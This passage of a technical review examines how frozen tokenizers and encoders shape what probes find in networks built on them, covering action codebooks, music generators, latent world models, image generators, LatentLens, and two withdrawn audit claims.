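where v_k is the token's vector from the frozen tokenizer and τ is a learned scale. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so tokens with similar vectors get similar probabilities.

The permuted-codebook control keeps the same vectors but randomly assigns them to the wrong tokens. The table shows success rates on three simulated tasks for VQ quantization, which uses a learned codebook, and FSQ quantization, which uses a fixed grid of values. Each of the eight tokens in an action has its own quantizer.

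| How the policy scores tokens | VQ | FSQ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 78.8% | 79.4% |
| Tokenizer's vectors, frozen | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Same vectors, randomly reassigned | 50.1% | 1.6% |
| Standard classifier, trained to favour tokens with similar actions | 78.6% | 77.6% |

Across four kinds of quantization, permuting the codebook vectors lowered success by an average of 64 points with shared quantizers and 70 with separate ones. The permutation changes only which vector belongs to which token, so this assignment must matter.

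The drop overstates the codebook's contribution, however, because the permuted policy does much worse than one that ignores the codebook. Permuted frozen vectors force the policy to treat unrelated actions as similar. A fairer baseline starts from random vectors and lets training adjust them. Using the tokenizer's own vectors instead added 7.6 points with shared quantizers and 21.3 with separate ones.

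The policies with the tokenizer's vectors predicted the exact token about as often as standard policies did. But for most quantizers, their wrong tokens usually produced actions closer to the right one than the standard policies' wrong tokens did. A probe that found similar actions close together in such a policy would partly be measuring the codebook that the developers built into the policy.

### Using raw patches as the codebook

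Dedieu and colleagues measured how much their survival-game agent gained from its codebook of raw image patches. The agent earned 43.4% of the maximum reward with a learned codebook for whole frames, 58.9% with a learned codebook for individual patches, and 65.0% with a codebook of raw patches.

Dedieu and colleagues credit the last gain to the fixed meaning of each code, which gives the world model (the network that predicts future frames) a stable target. But the experiment also replaces the learned encoder with raw patches, so the gain could come from either change. Training a codebook in advance and then freezing it would separate the two effects. The method also suits this game unusually well, because the game's world is drawn on a grid of 7 × 7 squares and performance is sensitive to patch size.

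Anyone can look at an entry and see what it depicts, which helps with interpretability. If index 12 is a picture of a tree, finding that the world model distinguishes index 12 from the others is no evidence that it has learned to recognize trees. Finding that the model treats several differently shaded tree patches alike would be more informative.

### Moving meaning to the first tokens

Codebook sizes can determine where meaning appears in a token sequence. *Taming the Entropy Cliff* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied tokenizers that turn an image into 256 tokens. With 16,384 possible codes at every position, the first two tokens were unique for 96.6% of the images in ImageNet's training set. A generator trained to predict the next token therefore sees almost no different images that begin with the same two tokens.

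Their alternative allows only two codes at the first position and gradually increases the number to 16,384:

K_t = 2 + 16,382 · (1 − cos(πt / 510)), for t = 0 to 255.

They averaged the encoder's vectors over the first few positions and trained a linear probe to identify the image's category.

| Codebook sizes | First 10 positions | All 256 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 16,384 | 27.12% | 48.02% |
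| Gradual increase, as above | 43.77% | 48.79% |

The total readable category information hardly changed, but much more of it was available in the first ten positions. The tokenizer's training used no category labels, and the probe didn't involve a generator. If a researcher later found that a generator built on these tokens determines the category before the details, that order might come from the tokenizer.

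However, the probe read the unquantized vectors, which the generator never receives. Under this schedule, the first ten codes can carry fewer than 30 bits in total, compared with 140 for the constant codebook. Thirty bits are more than enough to specify one of 1,000 categories, but testing whether the codes do so would require a probe on the codes themselves.

The effect of a codebook can also depend on the network that uses it. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) combined several kinds of quantization with several generators, keeping the tokenizers frozen, and found that the ranking of the quantizers changed with the generator. The result of an encoder swap tested with one downstream model may therefore not hold for others.

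### Music theory in music generators

Music generators such as MusicGen and Jukebox predict tokens from an audio codec, a tokenizer that compresses sound and can reconstruct it. In *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) probed both models for seven concepts, including notes, scales and tempo, using synthetic clips that each isolate one concept. As baselines, they also probed MusicGen's codec alone and a set of handcrafted features that describe the strength of different frequencies and how it changes over time. The average score combines R² for tempo with accuracy for the other concepts.

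| What the probe reads | Notes | Scales | Chord progressions | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen's codec | 0.729 | 0.383 | 0.330 | 0.701 |
| Handcrafted features | 0.941 | 0.972 | 0.868 | 0.936 |
| MusicGen, small | 0.897 | 0.949 | 0.942 | 0.950 |
| MusicGen, large | 0.866 | 0.905 | 0.901 | 0.929 |
| Jukebox | 0.951 | 0.978 | 0.971 | 0.984 |

MusicGen seems to have learned a great deal of music theory when compared with its codec, but it has hardly any advantage on average over the handcrafted features, and the large version does slightly worse than they do. Wei and colleagues conclude that future tests need concepts that such features can't easily capture. Chord progressions come closest to being such a concept, since the small MusicGen and Jukebox both clearly beat the handcrafted features on them.

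The codec's low scores also understate the information it passes to MusicGen. Wei and colleagues averaged the codec's vectors over the four seconds of each clip, which removes most information about the order of the chords. The handcrafted features include measures of change over time, and the language model's layers can mix information across time before the averaging. The codec's vectors also have only 128 dimensions, against 1,024 to 2,048 for MusicGen's layers. However, the probe read the codec's vectors before quantization, so it had access to details that MusicGen never receives.

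The paper doesn't report separate results for Jukebox's codec, so Jukebox's higher scores could partly reflect a better codec. It also doesn't test either generator with random weights. Passing the same codec tokens through an untrained MusicGen, with the same layer widths and averaging, would show how much of the improvement from 0.330 to 0.942 on chord progressions comes from mixing across time and how much required training.

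## Networks trained on top of frozen vision encoders

MusicGen predicts the tokens of a frozen audio codec. Many robot and video systems have the same design, except that the frozen encoder outputs continuous vectors instead of entries in a codebook. A pretrained vision encoder E turns each camera image o_t into one or more vectors, z_t = E(o_t). A second network, the predictor f, learns to forecast the encoder's next output from the current one and the robot's action a_t:

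ẑ_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t), with the loss ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖².

The frozen encoder and the network trained on top of it form a latent world model. DINO-WM, a 2025 system, uses DINOv2 as its encoder. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) explain in *LeWorldModel* that developers freeze the encoder because, if it also learned from the prediction loss, it might give every image the same vector, which would make the predictions perfect but useless.

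To choose an action, a planner typically samples many action sequences and uses the predictor to estimate the vectors each would lead to. It keeps the sequences whose final predicted vectors are closest to the encoder's vector for a goal image, samples new sequences near those, and repeats. The robot carries out the first few actions of the resulting sequence, then the planner runs again.

Researchers often test such a system by training a probe to read physical quantities, such as the position of a block, from the encoder's output z_t. The probe's score depends only on the encoder and would be the same if the predictor were random or missing. Probing the prediction ẑ_{t+1} doesn't fully solve the problem, because a predictor that copied its input would preserve everything in z_t that changes slowly.

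### Physics in the encoder alone

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed two video encoders with no predictor attached. V-JEPA 2 was trained to predict its own representations of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAEv2 to reconstruct the hidden pixels. A probe's accuracy at telling physically possible videos from impossible ones jumped from chance to 85–95% about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2. The direction of a moving ball became readable at the same depth, but its speed was readable from the earliest layers, perhaps because each input patch spans time as well as space.

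The encoder's layers help compute direction. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed attention between nearby patches at that depth, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying still images barely changed. A predictor built on this encoder would receive much of the result of that computation as input.

How much information an encoder seems to contain depends on the probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on pairs of similar videos, one plausible and one not, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe got both videos right. On the original V-JEPA, a linear probe scored 47.5%, a small neural network 87.7% and a probe with its own attention layers 95.0%. Guessing independently on each video would score 25%. The attention probe can compare moments in the video by itself, so it may have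 computed some of the information rather than read it from the encoder. A transformer predictor can make similar comparisons, so a linear probe on the encoder's output is a weak baseline for a linear probe on the predictor's activations.

### Replacing the predictor with an untrained one

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, trained the same small predictor on top of four frozen video encoders and used each combination to control a simulated robot arm. The planner followed a series of subgoals from an expert's demonstration. They then replaced the trained predictor with one that had random weights and left everything else unchanged. This is the untrained step of the three-way comparison, measured by task success instead of a probe's score. The table shows successes out of 30 attempts.

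| Encoder | Images | Task | Trained predictor | Untrained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Simulated snow | Close a door | 28 | 0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Clean | Close a door | 28 | 27 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Clean | Open a drawer | 30 | 0 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Clean | Close a door | 7 | 0 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Clean | Open a drawer | 14 | 0 |

The system in the second row needs no learned dynamics. Someone who saw only the 28 successes would probably have concluded that the predictor had learned how doors move. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that a planner can close a door greedily, by matching the next subgoal, and they don't count this case as evidence of world modelling.

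That explanation seems incomplete. The untrained predictor failed on the same clean task with VideoMAEv2, and random actions never succeeded. A random predictor has no information about which action moves the arm in which direction. It may have happened to favour actions that push the door, and repeating the test with several random predictors would show whether it did. The first two rows use different encoders, so they don't show that snow makes the trained predictor necessary.

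When the input had snow, noise or missing patches, V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts, V-JEPA 2 in 40, VideoPrism in 12 and VideoMAEv2 in 1. Alrasheed and colleagues treat this ranking as a measure of world-model quality because an untrained predictor failed completely in the one such case they tested (first row). But a trained predictor can be necessary without explaining the differences between systems. All four predictors had the same architecture and training tasks, so the ranking must come from the encoders, either directly or because some make the dynamics easier to learn.

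Their measurements of object position help separate the encoder's contribution from the predictor's. They trained a probe to read the position from the encoder's vectors, then applied it both to the encoder's output for the true future image and to the predictor's forecast ten steps ahead. The table gives the errors in millimetres.

| Encoder | True future image | Forecast | Added by the predictor |
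|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 8.6 | 19.7 | 11 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 9.1 | 29.7 | 21 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 15 |
| VideoPrism | 17.8 | 33.5 | 16 |

By this measure, V-JEPA 2.1 had one of the two best encoders and the least accurate predictor, yet it planned best when the images were degraded.

### Encoder error, predictor error and the excess

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, turned this kind of subtraction into a general test. They train a decoder D to recover the simulator's true state s from the encoder's vectors for real images, then freeze D and calculate three errors:

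E_repr = d(D(z_{t+1}), s_{t+1})

E_pred = d(D(ẑ_{t+1}), s_{t+1})

E_excess = E_pred − E_repr

Here d is the squared error in each component of the state, divided by that component's variance and averaged. E_repr doesn't involve the predictor. If the predictor were perfect, ẑ_{t+1} would equal z_{t+1} and the excess would be zero, however bad the decoder was.

| Environment | E_repr | E_pred | E_excess | Excess as a share of E_pred |
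|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (moving a dot through a doorway) | 0.00003 | 0.01017 | 0.01014 | 99.7% |
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 0.00260 | 0.00334 | 0.00074 | 22% |
| OGBench-Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | 0.24421 | 0.24492 | 0.00071 | 0.3% |

The excess is almost the same in PushT and OGBench-Cube, but in OGBench-Cube the encoder error is more than 300 times larger than the excess, which E_pred alone would not show. The test has little power in OGBench-Cube because the decoder can't read much of the state even from real images. It would miss any mistakes the predictor made about the parts it can't read, and small fluctuations in the decoder can outweigh the excess.

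It would also have made the predictor look worse than the evidence warrants. In OGBench-Cube, E_pred was higher than the error from assuming that everything keeps moving at its current velocity. But Cheung and He calculated that baseline from the true state, without a decoder, so even a perfect predictor's E_pred would have been about as high.

A small excess doesn't prove that a predictor is accurate, since the decoder may ignore the directions in which ẑ is wrong. Predicted vectors may also differ from any real encoder output, forcing the decoder to extrapolate. As a check, Cheung and He measured the distance between ẑ and z. Across 15 checkpoints on PushT, the average distance correlated with the average excess at 0.85, but for individual predictions the correlation was close to zero. The excess is therefore better for comparing versions of a model than for judging single predictions.

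Cheung and He tested Maes and colleagues' LeWorldModel, in which the encoder and predictor learn together. Further training changes both, so a fall in E_pred could come from either. With a frozen encoder, E_repr would stay the same and any improvement would have to come from the predictor.

They also nearly credited an added loss with an improvement that extra training alone produced. Adding a loss that trained the encoder to represent physical state lowered E_pred in TwoRoom by 91.8%, but the same amount of extra training without that loss lowered it by 93.1%. Neither version planned measurably better. On PushT, the first extra epoch lowered E_pred by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more epochs lowered E_pred by a further 11%, while success stayed between 93% and 95%.

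### Probing frozen and end-to-end world models

LeWorldModel avoids identical vectors with a penalty that keeps the encoder's outputs spread out. Maes and colleagues compared it with DINO-WM and with PLDM, another system that trains both parts together. The table shows the correlation between probe predictions and true values, first for a linear probe and then a small neural network.

| Property | DINO-WM (frozen encoder) | PLDM | LeWorldModel |
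|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, position of the dot | 0.824 / 0.999 | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.996 / 1.000 |
| PushT, position of the block | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.986 / 0.999 |
| PushT, angle of the block | 0.979 / 0.995 | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.902 / 0.990 |
| OGBench-Cube, position of the arm's tip | 0.996 / 0.999 | 0.974 / 0.993 | 0.991 / 0.998 |
| OGBench-Cube, rotation of the arm's tip | 0.828 / 0.917 | 0.056 / 0.117 | 0.124 / 0.213 |
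| OGBench-Cube, joint velocity | 0.763 / 0.852 | 0.115 / 0.536 | 0.095 / 0.386 |

The DINO-WM scores measure the features of DINOv2, which was not trained on any of these tasks. Maes and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training on about 124 million images accounts for its strong results on some properties. The size of the representation may also matter, because DINO-WM uses about 200 times as many tokens per image as LeWorldModel. If each vector comes from a single still image, DINO-WM's score for joint velocity presumably reflects regularities in how the arm moves through its task.

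In the other two systems, learning to predict did shape the encoder, so the scores could reflect something the world model learned. But the comparison doesn't include an untrained encoder, and the position of a coloured shape on a plain background may be easy to recover without training. In the robot simulation that Alrasheed and colleagues used, a linear probe on raw pixels located the robot's hand with an average error of 34 mm, compared with 211 mm for always guessing the mean position and 11 mm for V-JEPA 2.

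Probe scores also don't predict which system plans best. In TwoRoom, LeWorldModel's position scores match PLDM's, but LeWorldModel plans worse. DINO-WM has by far the lowest linear probe score there, and it also plans better than LeWorldModel.

### Viewing direction in an image generator

The input and a later layer can differ sharply when the network does a lot of processing between them. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, looked for the camera's viewing direction inside PixArt-α, a text-to-image generator. A separately trained autoencoder compresses the images, and a patch embedding turns noisy versions of these compressed images into PixArt-α's input tokens. Ding rendered scenes of a red and a blue sphere and kept the spheres' centres at the same pixels as the camera moved around them, so the direction could be inferred only from apparent size, shading, shadows and the floor.

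For each image, Ding subtracted the blue sphere's features from the red one's and measured how well one plane, shared by all scenes, described the way this difference changed with (cos α, sin α). The plane explained 29.7% of the variation at the input, 41.6% at the fifth block and 71.3% at the sixth. In a separate test, a linear probe given one image at a time was off by 30.6° at the input and 4.5° at the fourth block, compared with 90° for guessing.

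The input's score is low partly because Ding probed only the tokens at the centre of each sphere, which at the input describe mostly the sphere's surface. By the fourth block, attention could have added information about shadows and the floor to those tokens. A small neural network given measurements of the spheres and their shadows was off by only 2.4°, so good accuracy at the fourth block requires no more than collecting such measurements.

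PixArt-α's layers did better than the input or the geometric measurements when the camera moved outside the range of positions used to train the probes. The error was 6.5° at the fourth block, 63.4° for the geometric measurements and 92.1° for the input. This is good evidence that the layers convert direction into a more general form, at least for spheres. With scanned household objects, the error outside the range was 94.4°, and no single plane worked for all scenes. Testing an untrained PixArt-α would show how much of the gain on spheres comes from mixing tokens.

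Later blocks use the plane. Removing it at the sixth block raised the error at the seventh from 6.7° to 36.6°, while removing other directions with at least as much variance raised the error only to 8.8°. But when Ding set the plane to a new direction during image generation, the viewpoint moved by at most 7° instead of the requested 90° or 180°.

### Image tokens inside a language model

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, asked what image tokens mean inside a language model. In their main experiments, they froze the vision encoder and the language model and trained only a small projector between them, on images with detailed captions. Their method, LatentLens, compares the activation at an image token with the language model's activations for words in about 3 million captions, and lists the five closest words. GPT-5 then judged whether any of these words fitted the image.

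An average of 68% of image tokens were interpretable by this standard across 15 models and all the layers tested. Comparing activations with the input embedding table gave 32%, and LogitLens, which translates activations into predicted tokens, gave 24%. Earlier studies may therefore have found image tokens hard to interpret because of the tools they used.

The best evidence of where this meaning comes from is that, before any language-model layer had processed them, the image tokens already resembled words as they appear around layers 8 to 16. A word in a text takes several layers to reach that form, but the vision encoder and projector produced it directly. An interpretable image token deep inside a language model is therefore not evidence that the language model's layers identified what the image shows.

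Most tokens were also interpretable with DINOv2, which learned from images alone, so the encoder doesn't need training on captions to produce interpretable tokens. The captions used to train the projector may be enough. The percentages depend on a generous standard, since GPT-5 could accept a word for something elsewhere in the image or only conceptually related to it. LatentLens is also more likely to match by chance, because it draws its words from captions, while the other two methods choose from a vocabulary full of word fragments.

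### The gravitational-wave encoder

All these comparisons assume that the encoder has the training it is supposed to have. Sánchez Andreu (2026) withdrew a claim made in the first version of *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* because that assumption was probably false.

The first version used an image network called EfficientNet-B0, supposedly trained on brief disturbances in gravitational-wave detectors, to look for faults in machinery. The frozen network turned each short stretch of vibration into a vector z of 1,280 numbers. The detector calculated the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors from early recordings, then scored new ones by their distance from normal:

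S(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

In one test run, this score separated late recordings from early ones with an AUC of 0.9818, compared with 0.6520 for the same network trained on ImageNet. Sánchez Andreu concluded that gravitational-wave training had taught the network something about signal shapes that carried over to machines.

The saved vectors don't look like the output of a trained network. Their median length was 4.2 × 10⁻¹², compared with 15.2 for the ImageNet network. Newly initialized EfficientNets also produce vectors with lengths of around 10⁻¹², while the gravitational-wave network, when loaded correctly, produces a vector with a length of about 7 even for a blank input.

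The likely cause is a loading error. The file stores the network's weights inside a larger container. If a program loads the container instead of the weights inside it and ignores mismatched names, 311 entries stay at their initial values and no error appears. An old log lists 309 missing entries, which fits this explanation if the software version had changed slightly.

A second saved set of vectors, also with lengths near 10⁻¹², gave an AUC of 0.9812, and its scores correlated with the first set's at 0.99. Vectors this small can work well because the score doesn't depend on their overall scale. Multiplying every z by a constant c multiplies z − μ by c and Σ by c², and these factors cancel in the score.

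Sánchez Andreu also added a baseline of ten simple signal measurements, such as average strength and peak height, with the same detector.

| AUC | First run | Second run | Fourth run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently untrained network | 0.7016 | 1.0000 | 0.9818 |
| ImageNet network | 0.5378 | 0.9974 | 0.6520 |
| Ten signal measurements | 0.7160 | 0.9959 | 0.8487 |

Vibration strength alone scored 1.000 in the second run and 0.913 in the fourth. The apparently untrained network has a clear lead only in the fourth run, and Sánchez Andreu treats that lead as a hypothesis about random networks that needs testing with many known seeds.

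A separate claim about early warnings failed for a different reason. The first version reported a median warning of 190 minutes before bearing failure, but it used a reference period that ended at 20% of each bearing's known lifetime, and 15 of 17 warnings came within a minute of that point. With fixed reference periods, the median warning was 1.5 minutes for the network and 74 minutes for the ten measurements.

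The script that produced the original vectors is lost. Without it, Sánchez Andreu can't prove that the loading error occurred or rule out an undocumented step that changed the vectors afterwards. No one has run the correctly loaded network on the full test, so its real performance is unknown. Gravitational-wave training might still help with this task, but the published result isn't evidence that it does.

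### Two archives of cracking granite

A companion paper, *Auditing Representation-Induced Geometry in Acoustic-Emission Fracture Transients*, withdraws a similar claim about the sounds that granite emits as it cracks. Sanchez-Andreu (2026) had used the gravitational-wave network to turn each sound into a vector, scaled the vectors to length 1 and added up the angles between consecutive ones:

Θ = Σ_i arccos(ẑ_i · ẑ_{i−1}).

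This total was about 1.41 times as large for one archive of recordings as for the other. The first version of the paper credited the network's training with revealing the difference. The audit repeated the calculation with other versions of EfficientNet-B0.

| Network | Archive A | Archive B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave training | 12.44 | 17.56 | 1.411 |
| ImageNet training | 15.58 | 21.20 | 1.361 |
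| Random weights, first seed | 6.61 | 9.93 | 1.503 |
| Random weights, second seed | 6.21 | 9.21 | 1.484 |
| Random weights, third seed | 5.42 | 8.02 | 1.480 |

All three random networks show the contrast more strongly than the trained one, so the contrast doesn't require gravitational-wave training. Three seeds are enough to establish this, but not to estimate how much random networks vary. A loading error doesn't explain the result, because Sanchez-Andreu reproduced the original ratio almost exactly.

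Sanchez-Andreu also found that the archives' file names were swapped between the two experiments. Correcting this leaves the ratio unchanged, but the larger total now belongs to the rock compressed without surrounding pressure, and the smaller to the rock under 61.4 megapascals of surrounding pressure. With only one experiment per condition, the difference could come from the fracturing, the recording equipment or the selection of events. Direct measurements of the sounds, such as their frequency content, would be the natural baseline, and Sanchez-Andreu lists them among the next tests.
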